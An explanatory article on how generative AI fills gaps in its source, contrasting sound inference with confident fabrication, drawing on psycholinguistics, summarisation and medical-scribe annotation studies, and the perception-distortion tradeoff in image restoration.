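# Helpful inference and confident fabrication in generative AI

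## How a generator supplies what it was not told

Generative AI is software that produces text, pictures, sound or video on request. Its output almost always includes details the software was not given. A chatbot summarising a meeting supplies a reason that nobody stated, and a program sharpening a blurred photograph adds eyelashes that the camera did not record. Much of this extra content is right, and the software would be of little use without it. Some of it is false but presented as fact, such as a court ruling that was never made or a reference to an article that does not exist. Researchers usually call this false content "hallucination", though they disagree about what the word covers.

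Suppose a woman on her way to a meeting writes to a colleague, "Running late, the train again. Start without me, I'll send the budget tonight." The colleague asks a chatbot for a short summary to pass on to the team. Her message is the source, the material the output should be based on. Anything in the summary that is not in the message is an addition. The chatbot might add that her train was delayed, or that the budget is $40,000. Most readers would accept the addition about the train but object to the one about the budget.

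### Drawing from a distribution

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is all the text it has to work from at a given moment: the request, any attached documents, and whatever it has already written. From the context the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

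p(token i | context) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The program draws one token at random with these odds, appends it to the context and repeats the process. The temperature, T, controls how widely the odds are spread. When T is near zero, the program almost always picks the top-scoring token, while a larger T makes unlikely tokens more probable. Many systems also apply a "top-p" cutoff, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a set total, such as 0.95. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage, so a finished paragraph amounts to one draw from a distribution over possible paragraphs.

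The scores come from training, in which the model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and developers then adjust it toward answers that people or automatic graders rate well. A high probability therefore means that a token fits as a continuation, but it can fit for different reasons. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" scores high because the training text repeats the fact. After "She is late because her train was", "delayed" scores high because it can be inferred from the message and ordinary knowledge of trains. After "The budget is $", some numeral scores high because numerals follow dollar signs. A person would call these recalling, inferring and making something up. The program scores, converts and draws in the same way each time, and does not mark the token to show which it was.

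The budget figure shows why a model keeps generating text when the source leaves out a fact. Once the summary has reached "The budget is $", the probabilities of the possible next tokens must still add up to 1, and nearly all of that total falls on numerals. The missing figure can spread the total over more numerals, but cannot reduce it. A few tokens earlier, the model could have written "The message gives no figure" instead, but that sentence is also a continuation, and the model generates it only if training has made it likely at that point.

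A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) put each question to Gemma and Llama models in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five sampling settings. Some wrong answers became correct when the question was reworded without adding information, while others stayed wrong under every condition. For the errors that persisted, signals from inside the network worked better as a warning than signals from the output. So the network's internal state may well differ depending on whether the model has the fact, but the step that draws each token receives only the scores.

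Image models do the same for pictures. A common design, the diffusion model, starts with random noise and removes it in steps, using a network to steer each step toward images that fit the caption. The result is a sample from a distribution over pictures. Because every pixel needs a value, the model must fill in details that a sentence could leave out, such as the colour of a woman's coat as she stands on a railway platform.

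An older program makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, wanted to enlarge the tiny faces in surveillance footage. In their main tests the input measured 24 by 32 pixels and the output 96 by 128, so 768 known values had to yield 12,288 unknown ones. Countless sharp faces shrink to the same blurred one. Baker and Kanade looked for the most probable of them, using Bayes' rule:

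P(sharp | blurred) ∝ P(blurred | sharp) × P(sharp)

The first factor on the right is large only when shrinking the sharp face reproduces the input. The second, the prior, is larger for sharp images that look like faces. To build the prior, the program searched at each location for the training face whose coarse version best matched the input there, and used that face's fine detail as the prediction. The program chose the single most likely result, whereas a modern generator usually draws at random, but in both cases the missing detail comes from other examples that resemble the input.

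With enough training faces, the method beat ordinary interpolation on nearly every test face. It did worse than interpolation on a set of miscellaneous photographs, mostly outdoor scenes, because the prior did not suit the subject. Baker and Kanade acknowledged that enlargement adds no new information, but they expected that people shown the enlarged picture would be much more confident in saying whether they had seen the person before. Later researchers worked out how much such realism reduces accuracy.

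### The gaps that speakers leave

A generator that added nothing would still be a poor reader, because people write and speak assuming that their audience will fill things in. The philosopher Paul Grice traced this to cooperation, since participants in a conversation expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* lists two injunctions under his heading of Quantity: be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more informative than that. Speakers who follow the second leave out what hearers can supply. The woman on the train does not explain which meeting or whose budget she means, because her colleague knows.

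In *Comprehension and the Given-New Contract*, Clark and Haviland (1977) applied Grice's idea to how people process sentences. They wrote that speakers leave "gaping holes" between sentences and count on listeners to fill them. "Oscar had lipstick on his cheek. It was Olivia who kissed him" makes sense only to someone who concludes that a kiss left the lipstick. They called this step bridging, and Haviland and Clark (1974) had measured how long it takes. Sixteen people read pairs of sentences and pressed a button when they understood the second. They took an average of 835 milliseconds to understand "The beer was warm" after reading that Horace got beer out of the car, and 1,016 after reading that he got picnic supplies out. In the second case, they had to work out that the supplies included beer.

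Haviland and Clark ran another version to test whether the word "beer" was simply easier to read the second time. Both opening sentences now contained the word, but one said only that Horace was especially fond of beer. The gap shrank but remained, at about 140 milliseconds. People do seem to build the missing link quickly, as part of understanding.

Some bridging inferences are safer than others. Clark's companion paper, *Bridging*, distinguishes necessary parts of a scene, probable parts, and parts that a reader would never think of unprompted. A room has a ceiling and probably has windows, but a reader assumes it has chandeliers only if the next sentence mentions "the chandeliers". Clark also proposed that listeners build the shortest bridge that makes sense of what the speaker said, and assume nothing beyond it. This rule matters for machines because mentioning the chandeliers depends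 on a speaker who has seen the room, and a machine that adds them to a summary on its own has no such speaker to rely on.

The method is fallible even between people. After reading "Mavis liked Marvin very much. What he did was give her a diamond brooch", one reader decides that the brooch won Mavis's affection and another that Marvin gave it to return her affection. Clark and Haviland admitted that they could not say how listeners choose a bridge, beyond the preference for short ones.

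### Five additions to one message

Back to the late train. Here are five things that a summary might add, from the best supported to the worst.

1. *Her train was delayed.* The message blames the train without saying what went wrong. She might have missed it. Still, a delay is the shortest bridge from "the train" to "running late", and almost any reader would build it.
2. *She often takes the train.* "Again" commits her to at least one earlier occasion of train trouble, just as "Elizabeth is here again", one of Clark and Haviland's examples, takes an earlier visit for granted. Getting from "at least once before" to "often" takes some common knowledge about commuting.
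3. *She will email the budget.* She wrote "send". Email is likely in an office in the way that windows are likely in a room, but a shared folder would fit her words equally well.
4. *She apologised.* The message contains no apology. Messages about lateness contain one so often that the phrase fits the genre, and fit is what raises a continuation's probability. One could defend it as a gloss on her tone, but the summary reports an act that the message does not show.
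5. *The budget is $40,000.* Nothing in the message or in common knowledge favours this figure over $15,000.

The delay, the regular commute and the email are inferences, or additions that the source and common knowledge give good reason to believe. The apology and the figure are fabrications, or specific additions presented as fact without adequate support. A strict editor might cut the email too, and researchers who score additions often use graded schemes because of such borderline cases.

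Faithfulness is an output's agreement with its source, and factuality is its agreement with the world. An output can have one without the other. Suppose the budget really is $40,000. The summary that gave that figure is then true but unfaithful. The figure is still a fabrication, because the chatbot had no basis for it and would have stated a wrong one in the same tone. Checking the figure against the company's accounts would not reveal that the chatbot made it up. Now suppose the train ran on time and the woman overslept. "The train made her late" is then faithful to her message but false, and comparing the summary with the message could not catch the error.

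Wording can close part of this gap. "She says the train made her late" is true even if she overslept. Human listeners make the same distinction effortlessly. Clark and Haviland pointed out that a person can follow what a speaker is assuming, and record it as the speaker's view, without believing it.

Wording can also make a fabrication harder to notice. Clark and Haviland describe an experiment in which the psychologist Peter Hornby read people a sentence and then showed them a picture for a twentieth of a second. If the picture shows a girl petting a cat, "It is the boy who is petting the cat" has its mistake in the part the sentence asserts, and people missed mistakes of this kind 39% of the time. "It is the girl who is petting the dog" has its mistake in the part the sentence takes for granted, and people missed these 72% of the time. If the effect carries over to unhurried reading, the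 team is more likely to miss a fabricated figure in "She will send the $40,000 budget tonight" than in "The budget is $40,000".

### "Hallucination" and its rivals

Baker and Kanade used "hallucination" as the name for a success, describing the pixels they added as "in effect, hallucinated". Their second paper, *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* (2002), applied the word to a whole class of algorithms that recognise features in a poor image and sharpen them accordingly. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) traces how the word came to mean a fault. Researchers in image captioning and object detection began to use it for objects that a program reported but the picture did not contain. By 2017 writers on machine translation were complaining of fluent output unrelated to the input, and that too came to be called hallucination. This was the same kind of filling-in,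 but a translation has to be faithful to its source, so plausible extra content is a defect.

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the word "hallucination" spread to medicine, law and newspapers, and its meaning loosened further. Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases and collected 333 records that define AI hallucination. They found no consistent definition, and some definitions contradicted each other. Specialists are not much more consistent. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from openly expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

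Psychiatrists also object to "hallucination" because it means a perception without a stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing. They add that the metaphor ties software faults to schizophrenia. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) reports the case for "confabulation", which avoids the reference to perception. It is the clinical term for false memories that a patient produces with no intent to deceive, so it implies a gap in memory and an honest attempt to fill it. Some errors do fit the description of a gap, and Kim and colleagues reserve the term for wrong answers that no rewording corrects. But it is harder to call a program honest, and "confabulation", like "hallucination", is a psychiatric term.

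In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater take the word from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a bullshitter, unlike a liar, does not care whether a statement is true. They argue that chatbots produce text that looks like a claim about the world with no concern for its truth. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they add that this holds even when the text is true. Their account fits the drawing step well, but because the word covers every output, it cannot be used to pick out the bad ones. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three words because they think the human mind is the wrong model for a chatbot's errors.

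If the $40,000 figure happened to be correct, its classification would depend on the term used. Under Kim and colleagues' definition, it would not be a hallucination, because it would not be wrong. It would be one under the older definition from research on summarising, which covers any content the source does not support. Under Hicks and colleagues' definition, both the figure and the delayed train would be bullshit. "Fabrication", which about 40% of researchers preferred in a survey that Kim and colleagues cite, would apply to the figure but not the train, provided that it means a lack of support rather than a lack of truth.

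## Which additions to a text count as supported

To measure how often a system fabricates, researchers need a rule for telling fabrication from inference. They usually give annotators a source and an output, ask them to mark everything in the output that the source does not support, and count the marks. The count depends partly on the instructions, which researchers have been rewriting since 2020. They disagree mainly about how much of their own knowledge annotators may use.

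### Unsupported but true

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied summaries of BBC news articles and called a summary hallucinated if any words in it lacked support in the article. They divided hallucinations into two kinds, using terms that later researchers kept. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the article, while an extrinsic one adds material that the article does not contain.

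One article was about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, with Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely opponent. One program's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This was intrinsic, because Khan and the office both appear in the article but nothing there indicates that he had held it. Another program's summary contained the name "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin". No such person exists, so the name was extrinsic. The same sentence dated the election to 2016, which was correct but also extrinsic, because the year doesn't appear in the article.

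For each of 500 articles, trained annotators judged five summaries, four written by programs and one by the journalist, with three annotators judging each summary. All three marked at least one of the same words as hallucinated in 73% to 79% of the programs' summaries and 76.9% of the journalists' summaries. The journalists knew the story they were introducing and often included true facts that the rest of the article did not repeat. The difference was clearer for intrinsic hallucinations, which appeared in 7.4% of the journalists' summaries and 17% to 20% of the programs' summaries.

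Maynez and colleagues exempted paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article, so their annotators were not following a purely literal rule. The limits of that exemption are unclear. They give "President Obama" as an example of an intrinsic hallucination by a journalist, where the article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, but many readers would call that an inference.

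Annotators then checked the hallucinated summaries against Wikipedia and Google, and found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Maynez and colleagues still argued that a summary may draw on background knowledge if this improves it and keeps it factual, though they acknowledged that the field had no consensus on this.

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found a much larger share of true additions. They labelled the 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 summaries that BART, a newer program, wrote of BBC articles. The articles supported 67.7% of these. Another 15.5% were unsupported but true, and 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to verify. In one summary, BART changed "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", although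 the article contained neither his first name nor his title. The addition helps a reader who has forgotten who he is.

About half of BART's unsupported details were therefore true, compared with fewer than one in ten in the earlier study. BART may have learned more facts in training, but the two teams also counted differently. Maynez and colleagues judged each summary as a whole and accepted it as true only if all three annotators agreed. Under that method, the correct year in the Goldwin sentence does not count because the name is wrong, whereas Cao and colleagues would have scored the year and the name separately.

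They also tried to measure support with probabilities. They hid one item e, such as "Jean-Claude", and had a language model predict it from the rest of the summary, c. A second model predicted it from c together with the article, S:

prior = P(e | c)

posterior = P(e | c, S)

If the article barely changes an item's probability, it probably offers no evidence for the item. A simple classifier used the probabilities with and without the article, plus whether the item appeared in it. The classifier predicted whether items were true with 91% accuracy, against 81% using appearance alone. Adding the probabilities barely improved predictions of whether the article supported an item (93.1% against 92.9%). For names and numbers, support mostly depends on whether they appear in the source. Relationships, motives and diagnoses are harder to judge because a source can give good evidence for them without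 naming them.

### Reading between the lines of a conversation

News articles explain who people are, but friends chatting do not need to. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) had GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a smaller open model, summarise conversations from SAMSum, a collection of short chats that linguists made up, and DialogSum, a collection of real spoken dialogues. Two freelance fact-checkers with training in linguistics marked every phrase that distorted the conversation or lacked evidence in it. One of the researchers then sorted the marked phrases by type.

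About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one marked phrase. Across the two language models, roughly 38% of errors were "circumstantial inferences", a category Ferracane and colleagues had to create for inferences based on circumstantial but not direct evidence in the conversation. In summaries by BART, an older model, only 1% of errors were of this kind, and more than half of all errors were errors of logic, such as a wrong verb or a misplaced "not".

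In one of the chats, Greg tells Betsy that he has to work late. She asks, "What about Johnny?", and they argue about who should collect him from kindergarten. GPT-4 called Johnny "their son". Neither Greg nor Betsy says that he is, but most readers would assume it. Ferracane and colleagues explain such omissions with Grice's principle of Quantity.

The evidence is weaker in another chat, where Cameron calls Peyton "honey" and explains that there is no time to come home with a video game. The summary says Peyton is Cameron's daughter. But people also call their partners "honey", and nothing in the lines that Ferracane and colleagues quote suggests a daughter rather than a son. This addition has the same label as the one in the previous chat, so the label covers both near certainties and guesses.

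The researchers counted all of these as errors, but argued that many are reasonable in casual conversation and that how much such an error matters depends on the setting. Concluding that a patient has diabetes because a doctor discussed blood sugar is more serious than concluding that two people are related.

The fact-checkers were told not to mark common knowledge or logical inference, but they did not always agree on what to mark. The phrases they chose overlapped by 67%, where 100% means identical marking. Automatic checking was even harder. When asked whether a summary was consistent with its conversation, ChatGPT scored 73% on the older programs' summaries but only 60% on those by GPT-4 and Alpaca, where guessing would score 50%. With a separate prompt describing each type of error and a few worked examples, it reached 70%.

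### Labels for the grey area

If annotators disagree about borderline additions, one solution is to give the border its own labels. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, used three for summaries of short passages:

- *Questionable*: not clearly a hallucination, so the verdict may depend on whom one asks.
- *Benign*: clearly a hallucination, but one that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports, so that a reader accepts or welcomes it.
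- *Unwanted*: clearly a hallucination, without that excuse. It is intrinsic if the passage contradicts it, and extrinsic if it is not supported, inferable or factual.

This narrows "extrinsic", which for Maynez and colleagues included true additions like "2016". It also leaves no clear place for a lucky guess, such as an invented budget figure that happens to be right. The figure is factual, so it is not extrinsic, but it is not benign either, because no knowledge or reasoning supports it. Another weakness of "benign" is that it combines a judgement about evidence with one about whether readers will mind, when readers can dislike a well-supported detail or welcome an unsupported one.

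The test set contains 660 summaries, written by ten models from eight families that each summarised the same 66 passages. Bao and colleagues chose passages for which automatic detectors disagreed about most of the summaries, reasoning that software can already catch obvious errors. The eleven annotators were graduate students and machine-learning engineers, most of whom specialised in detecting hallucinations. Two or three of them labelled each summary independently and then discussed their differences. They were encouraged to keep their labels if they were confident.

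Annotators agreed less when grey-area cases were included. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.748 for summaries that annotators called either consistent or unwanted. It fell to 0.679 when the researchers added the benign cases to the consistent ones, and to 0.58 when they also included "questionable" as a separate class. These figures are from after the discussion. Before it, alpha could be as low as 0, which Bao and colleagues take as a sign that even experienced people miss hallucinations.

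The ranking of the models also depended on which labels were counted. When only unwanted hallucinations counted, GPT-4o had the lowest rate, 39%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth with 49%. When questionable and benign ones counted too, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest rate, 62%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to a tie for seventh with 84%. For 21% of Claude's summaries, the worst label was "benign". The rates are high because the samples are deliberately hard, and all ten models are from 2024 or earlier. A company choosing a model from this table would first have to decide whether it minds benign additions.

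*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) sorts unclear cases by their cause. It labels a sentence "Out-Dependent" if checking it requires knowledge from outside the source, and "Ambiguous" if the verdict depends on how the sentence is interpreted. The paper's benchmark applies this scheme to 2,044 sentences. In one of its examples, the source describes a man wearing a green jacket, and the summary says he won the Masters, the golf tournament whose winner receives one. Whether a reader sees this as an inference or an invention depends on whether they know the custom. Bao and colleagues had met the same problem in a trial run, when their annotators struggled with European sports terms, and they dropped those passages. Labelling such sentences keeps them in the data and records what the verdict depends on.

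### Five tiers for a doctor's note

The outside-knowledge problem is acute in medicine. AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. A good note contains things nobody said aloud, because doctors translate patients' words into medical terms and record what they think is wrong. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), from Augnito Research, argues that evaluators mistake these normal additions for hallucinations, and proposes sorting a note's content into five tiers instead.

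| Tier | In the conversation | In the note | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | "I have a headache" | Headache | Supported |
| 2. Paraphrase or drug synonym | Pain after every meal; Glucophage | Postprandial pain; metformin | Supported |
| 3. Inference | Burning upper-abdominal pain, antacid use | Likely peptic ulcer disease | Supported |
| 4. Speculated overreach | "No family history" | Family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
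| 5. Contradiction | Patient denies drinking alcohol | Alcohol-related condition | Hallucinated |

To test the idea, the researchers had a language model write notes from 100 anonymised consultations. A model acting as judge then checked every claim under two sets of instructions. Under the literal version, it had to flag anything not directly stated in the conversation. Under the inference-aware version, it had to look for a statement, synonym or paraphrase anywhere in the facts from the consultation, then consider whether a trained clinician would reasonably draw the conclusion. It was to flag the claim only if both checks failed. It always had to flag some claims, including a drug dose with no equivalent in the conversation or a test that nobody mentioned. In this version, the judge could also look up medical terms and drug names in reference databases.

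The literal judge flagged 35.2% of claims on average, the inference-aware judge 9.1%, and human annotators 10.4%. *Beyond Literal Summarization* concludes that most of the literal judge's flags came from the evaluation method rather than real errors.

That conclusion is probably right, but the drop from 35% to 9% does not measure how much medical inference the notes contain. The literal judge flagged "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and flagged lisinopril because he had used its brand name, Zestril. Few people who favour a strict rule would object to either substitution. The study does not report how much of the drop came from synonyms like these and how much from diagnoses. It describes the human annotators as trained clinicians, but does not report how many there were or how often they agreed with each other. The averages could also match even if the judge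 and the humans flagged different claims.

The tiers need refining. The example of speculated overreach is really a contradiction, because the patient said there was no family history. A worked case in the same study has a better example of overreach, a family history of colorectal cancer recorded for a man who mentioned only his father's stomach ulcers. The contradiction in that case is a sulfonamide allergy, recorded although the man named penicillin when the doctor asked about drug allergies. This contradicts him only if his answer was complete, which has to be inferred from what a cooperative speaker would mention. Confusing the two tiers does not affect the rates, because both receive the same verdict.

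The boundary between inference and overreach matters more, and the study includes enough of its example to test it. In the example, a man has had burning pain in his upper stomach for three weeks and takes ibuprofen, which can cause ulcers, almost every day. The doctor orders a breath test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can also cause ulcers. No one says he has an ulcer, but any doctor reading the conversation would suspect one.

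The table's example is "likely" peptic ulcer disease. The note omits "likely" and lists "Peptic ulcer disease" as an assessment, although the doctor has just told the man that they need to do some tests. The conversation supports a suspicion more strongly than a diagnosis, and a scheme based only on whether a clinician would infer the condition does not capture that difference.

Two other claims that the study counts as supported are more doubtful. One is that the man was "alert, in no acute distress", which it counts because the phrase is standard for a patient with normal vital signs. But no one measures or mentions vital signs in the transcript. The other is a plan to consider referral to a specialist if symptoms persist, which it counts because such a referral is standard care, although the doctor never brought it up. A note is supposed to record what this doctor planned, not what guidelines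 recommend. Adding the referral because it is standard is the same mistake as adding an apology to the late traveller's message because people who are late usually apologise.

The note also gives the man's age as 54 and his smoking history as 15 pack-years. One pack-year means a pack a day for a year. He said he had smoked for about 15 years but didn't say how much, so the figure assumes a pack a day. His age does not appear in the conversation. It may have come from his chart, which the doctor consults, in which case the transcript was not the only source. These are small details, but later readers would have little reason to question numbers that look like measurements.

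Other studies examine scribes in everyday use rather than test transcripts. *One note in three* (2026) is a census of three deployed products. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares AI drafts with the final notes to see how clinicians change words such as "likely", the kind of word that was omitted from the ulcer diagnosis.

### Paris and Thailand

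When the source is a picture, there is often no wording to match, so even a strict annotator has to interpret it. For *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) collected 20,000 answers in four languages to questions about images, and had three people mark the hallucinations in each answer. They instructed the annotators to mark anything inaccurate or "more specific than it should be, given the provided image".

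Calling a street "a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background, but calling a generic tropical beach "a beach in Thailand" is not. "The man is a teacher" needs a clear sign, such as a class of students in front of him, and saying that a restaurant serves "Mexican food" also needs evidence in the picture. Even an explanation such as "He looks sad because he lost his job" is acceptable if the man is packing his office belongings into a box beside a termination notice.

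How well a picture supports a location depends on how well it rules out the alternatives. The Eiffel Tower rules out almost every city except Paris, although Las Vegas has a smaller copy. A palm-lined beach rules out very few tropical countries. The same test explains the difficulty with the ulcer. Acid reflux would cause much the same complaints, and the note also lists reflux, so the evidence narrows the possibilities but doesn't show which one is correct.

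The test also gives a reason to care about hedging, which researchers treat inconsistently. Mickus and colleagues call expressions of uncertainty desirable and say that annotators should not mark them. Under the guidelines, annotators should still judge the underlying claim, so "this might be Thailand" can still earn a mark for "Thailand". *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting hallucinations in answers to factual questions, treats a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty as an ordinary error, so adding "might" is enough to keep it from counting as a hallucination. If the aim is to judge what the source supports, both the claim and its wording matter, because a picture of a tropical beach supports "somewhere tropical, possibly Thailand" much better than "Thailand".

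Hwang, Head and Callison-Burch (2023) were more accepting of additions in an earlier study, *Grounded Intuition of GPT-Vision's Abilities with Scientific Images*. They examined 42 descriptions that an early OpenAI vision model wrote of scientific figures, pages and code, and argued that general knowledge and sensible inference are useful forms of hallucination. For example, the model added that egg biryani is an Indian dish, and explained that a dashed line labeled "Human" marked human-level performance on a graph. A blind reader relying on such descriptions would probably want both additions.

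The researchers also warned that the model could have guessed a correct answer. It reported that the error rates in a table fell as the amount of training data grew, but tables of this kind usually show that pattern, so it could have said this without reading the numbers. In a separate trial, the researchers relabelled a photograph of a steak as "Chicken Noodle Soup", and the model described a bowl of dark broth with a dollop of cream. A correct inference and a lucky assumption can produce the same sentence, but a wrong assumption can produce a false description, as it did with the steak.

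### The strict rule and the permissive one

A strict rule allows a summary to contain only what is in its source, while a permissive rule also allows anything a competent reader would infer. Hardly anyone defends either rule in its pure form. Maynez and colleagues exempted inferences but still flagged "President Obama", and the inference-aware medical judge still had to reject invented doses. In practice, researchers disagree about how much knowledge to assume the reader has.

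The strict rule is easier to apply consistently because annotators don't have to decide what a competent reader knows. In a study by Cao and colleagues, where the task was mostly to check whether names and numbers appeared in an article or on the web, agreement was 0.81 on a scale similar to Krippendorff's. In *Halluscoring 2026*, where two annotators compared answers with verified facts, agreement ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. Mickus and colleagues, who allowed plausible visual inference, reported agreement of only 0.41 to 0.57 on whether an answer contained any hallucination. The statistics and tasks differ, so only the large gaps mean much. High agreement does not make a rule right, since people could agree perfectly on whether the word "emesis" was spoken even if that were the wrong test of support.

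A better argument for strictness is that people use some texts as evidence of what someone said or did. A later doctor may read "family history of diabetes" as something the patient reported, and prescribe accordingly. People also use witness statements and meeting minutes as evidence. In such texts, even a correct inference does harm if readers can't tell that nobody said it, because they won't know which parts to check. The steak and the error table give another reason for caution. People who allow inference trust that the system made one, and the text alone may not show whether it did.

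The best argument for the permissive rule is that speakers rely on others to fill the gaps they leave, so a summary that leaves those gaps unfilled can misrepresent them. Betsy's question about Johnny makes little sense unless the reader assumes he is a child in her care. The strict rule also fails a large share of good professional writing, including three-quarters of the BBC journalists' introductions. If most flags are false alarms, a reviewer may start to ignore them and miss the invented allergy. *Beyond Literal Summarization* adds that training models to meet such a strict measure could suppress reasoning that doctors need.

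The permissive argument is weaker for Juncker's title. The title is true and helpful, but a reader who knew nothing about European politics could not work it out from the article, so it needs checking against other sources. Researchers who accept both this addition and "their son Johnny" do so for different reasons. An error in the title would misstate a fact about Juncker, whereas an error in "their son Johnny" would misrepresent what the speakers meant.

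An addition should have more evidence behind it when the stakes are higher. Ferracane and colleagues' diabetes example suggests that an inference good enough for a summary of a family chat may be too weak for a medical record. The evidence is the same in both cases, but a mistake in the medical record does more harm. It therefore makes sense to judge first how well the source supports an addition, and then whether that support is enough for the purpose. FaithBench's "benign" label combines these two judgments, which makes the labels hard to reuse when the stakes are higher.

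Disagreement between annotators has at least two causes, which call for different remedies. Sometimes one person has missed something, and more careful reading can fix that. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) compared human labels on two older collections of summaries with the verdicts of language models. The adjudicators who settled the differences mostly sided with the models, and the share of examples with hallucinations rose from 18.4% to 20.5% in one collection and from 51.9% to 56.2% in the other. The models often gave detailed reasons and pointed to the offending words, which may have made their verdicts more persuasive as well as easier to check. Still, the result fits Bao and colleagues' experience that discussion greatly improved agreement.

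Other disagreements remain because people bring different knowledge to the source or differ about how much can be inferred from it. The golf fan and the newcomer may both have read the sentence about the green jacket carefully and still disagree. A majority vote would make the label depend on how many of the voters happened to be golf fans.

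## Why realistic detail in restored images is less accurate

Invented detail is easier to test for in photographs than in text, because annotators may never agree on how much a text implies. A researcher can take a sharp picture, blur or shrink it, have a program restore it, and measure how far the result is from the original. These experiments, and the mathematics behind them, show that a poor program can be improved in both realism and accuracy, but the best programs can make their pictures more realistic only by making them less like the original.

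Image restoration means undoing blur, noise or lost resolution, or filling in a missing area. Many sharp originals can fit the same degraded picture. Suppose a program shrinks a photograph by replacing each block of four pixels with their average. An average brightness of 100 could come from four pixels of 100, or from two of 50 and two of 150. A program that enlarges the picture again can return the most probable original, as the early face enlarger did when its makers used "hallucinated" as praise. It can also average all the candidates, or draw one at random according to their probabilities.

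### Accuracy against realism

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, judge such programs by two standards. Distortion is the average distance between a restored picture and its true original, such as the squared difference in brightness added up over all the pixels. Perceptual quality is how closely a program's outputs, taken as a population, resemble natural images, whether or not any of them matches its own original. Blau and Michaeli relate it to a guessing game. A judge sees either a real image or a restored one, with equal odds, and has to say which it is. The best possible judge is right with probability

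½ + ½ · TV(real, restored)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two populations have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap. At 0, even a perfect judge can do no better than toss a coin. A program could achieve this by ignoring its input and returning random photographs, though its distortion would be terrible.

The conflict between the standards already appears in a single pixel. Suppose that, given the blurred input, its true brightness X has mean m and variance s². The guess with the smallest expected squared error is m, and that error is s². But a picture made of such averages looks blurred, because averaging flattens the small differences that make up hair or grass. To get realistic texture, the program can draw a value X′ from the distribution that X has, given the input. Then

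E[(X′ − X)²] = E[(X′ − m)²] + E[(X − m)²] = s² + s² = 2s²

The cross term is zero because the random draw is independent of the truth, given the input. The draw varies as much as the truth does, but its variations don't match the truth's, so it adds its own error to the existing uncertainty. The same calculation applies to every pixel in a picture.

If a blurred digit is a 3 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, a program that always answers 3 is wrong 40% of the time. A program that draws realistically answers 3 in 60% of cases, whatever the true digit is, so it is wrong with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Averaging the two digits gives an unreadable grey smear. The table also lists the expected squared error for a pixel that has ink in the 8 (value 1) and none in the 3 (value 0).

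| Strategy | Wrong digit | Squared error per such pixel | Realistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the 3 and the 8 | No readable digit | 0.24 | No |
| Always answer 3 | 40% | 0.40 | Singly, but not as a population |
| Draw a 3 or an 8 with these odds | 48% | 0.48 | Yes |

Each 3 from the program that always returns a 3 looks genuine, but someone who went through thousands of its outputs would notice that there were no 8s. Blau and Michaeli produced a similar effect with a mix of handwritten digits and blank squares. As they added noise, a program that always returned the most probable original returned more and more blanks.

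Blau and Michaeli also proved that, whether distortion is measured by squared error or in any other way, a stricter limit on it never improves the best achievable realism and usually worsens it. A program that is already very accurate has to lose a lot of realism to become slightly more accurate, and a very realistic one has to lose a lot of accuracy to become slightly more realistic. They compared 16 programs that enlarge photographs fourfold, and none combined the lowest error with the best realism. The most realistic programs had a root-mean-square error nearly √2 (about 1.4) times that of the most accurate ones, which means nearly twice the squared error.

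Perfect realism never requires more than this doubling of the error, and it can require less. Suppose the true brightness follows a bell curve with variance 1, and the camera adds noise with variance 1. The average guess then has an expected squared error of 0.5, and a random draw has an error of 1.0. Multiplying the average guess by √2 gives the outputs the same spread as real brightness values and raises the error only to 0.59.

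### Twice the inherent uncertainty

Stretching the average works because Blau and Michaeli's definition compares whole populations. For any one noisy reading, the stretched guess is always the same number, even though many true values are possible. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition. For each degraded picture, a program's possible outputs must have the same distribution as the originals that could have produced that picture. Only a program that picks each possible original with its true probability is then perfectly realistic, and its squared error is always double that of the unstretched average.

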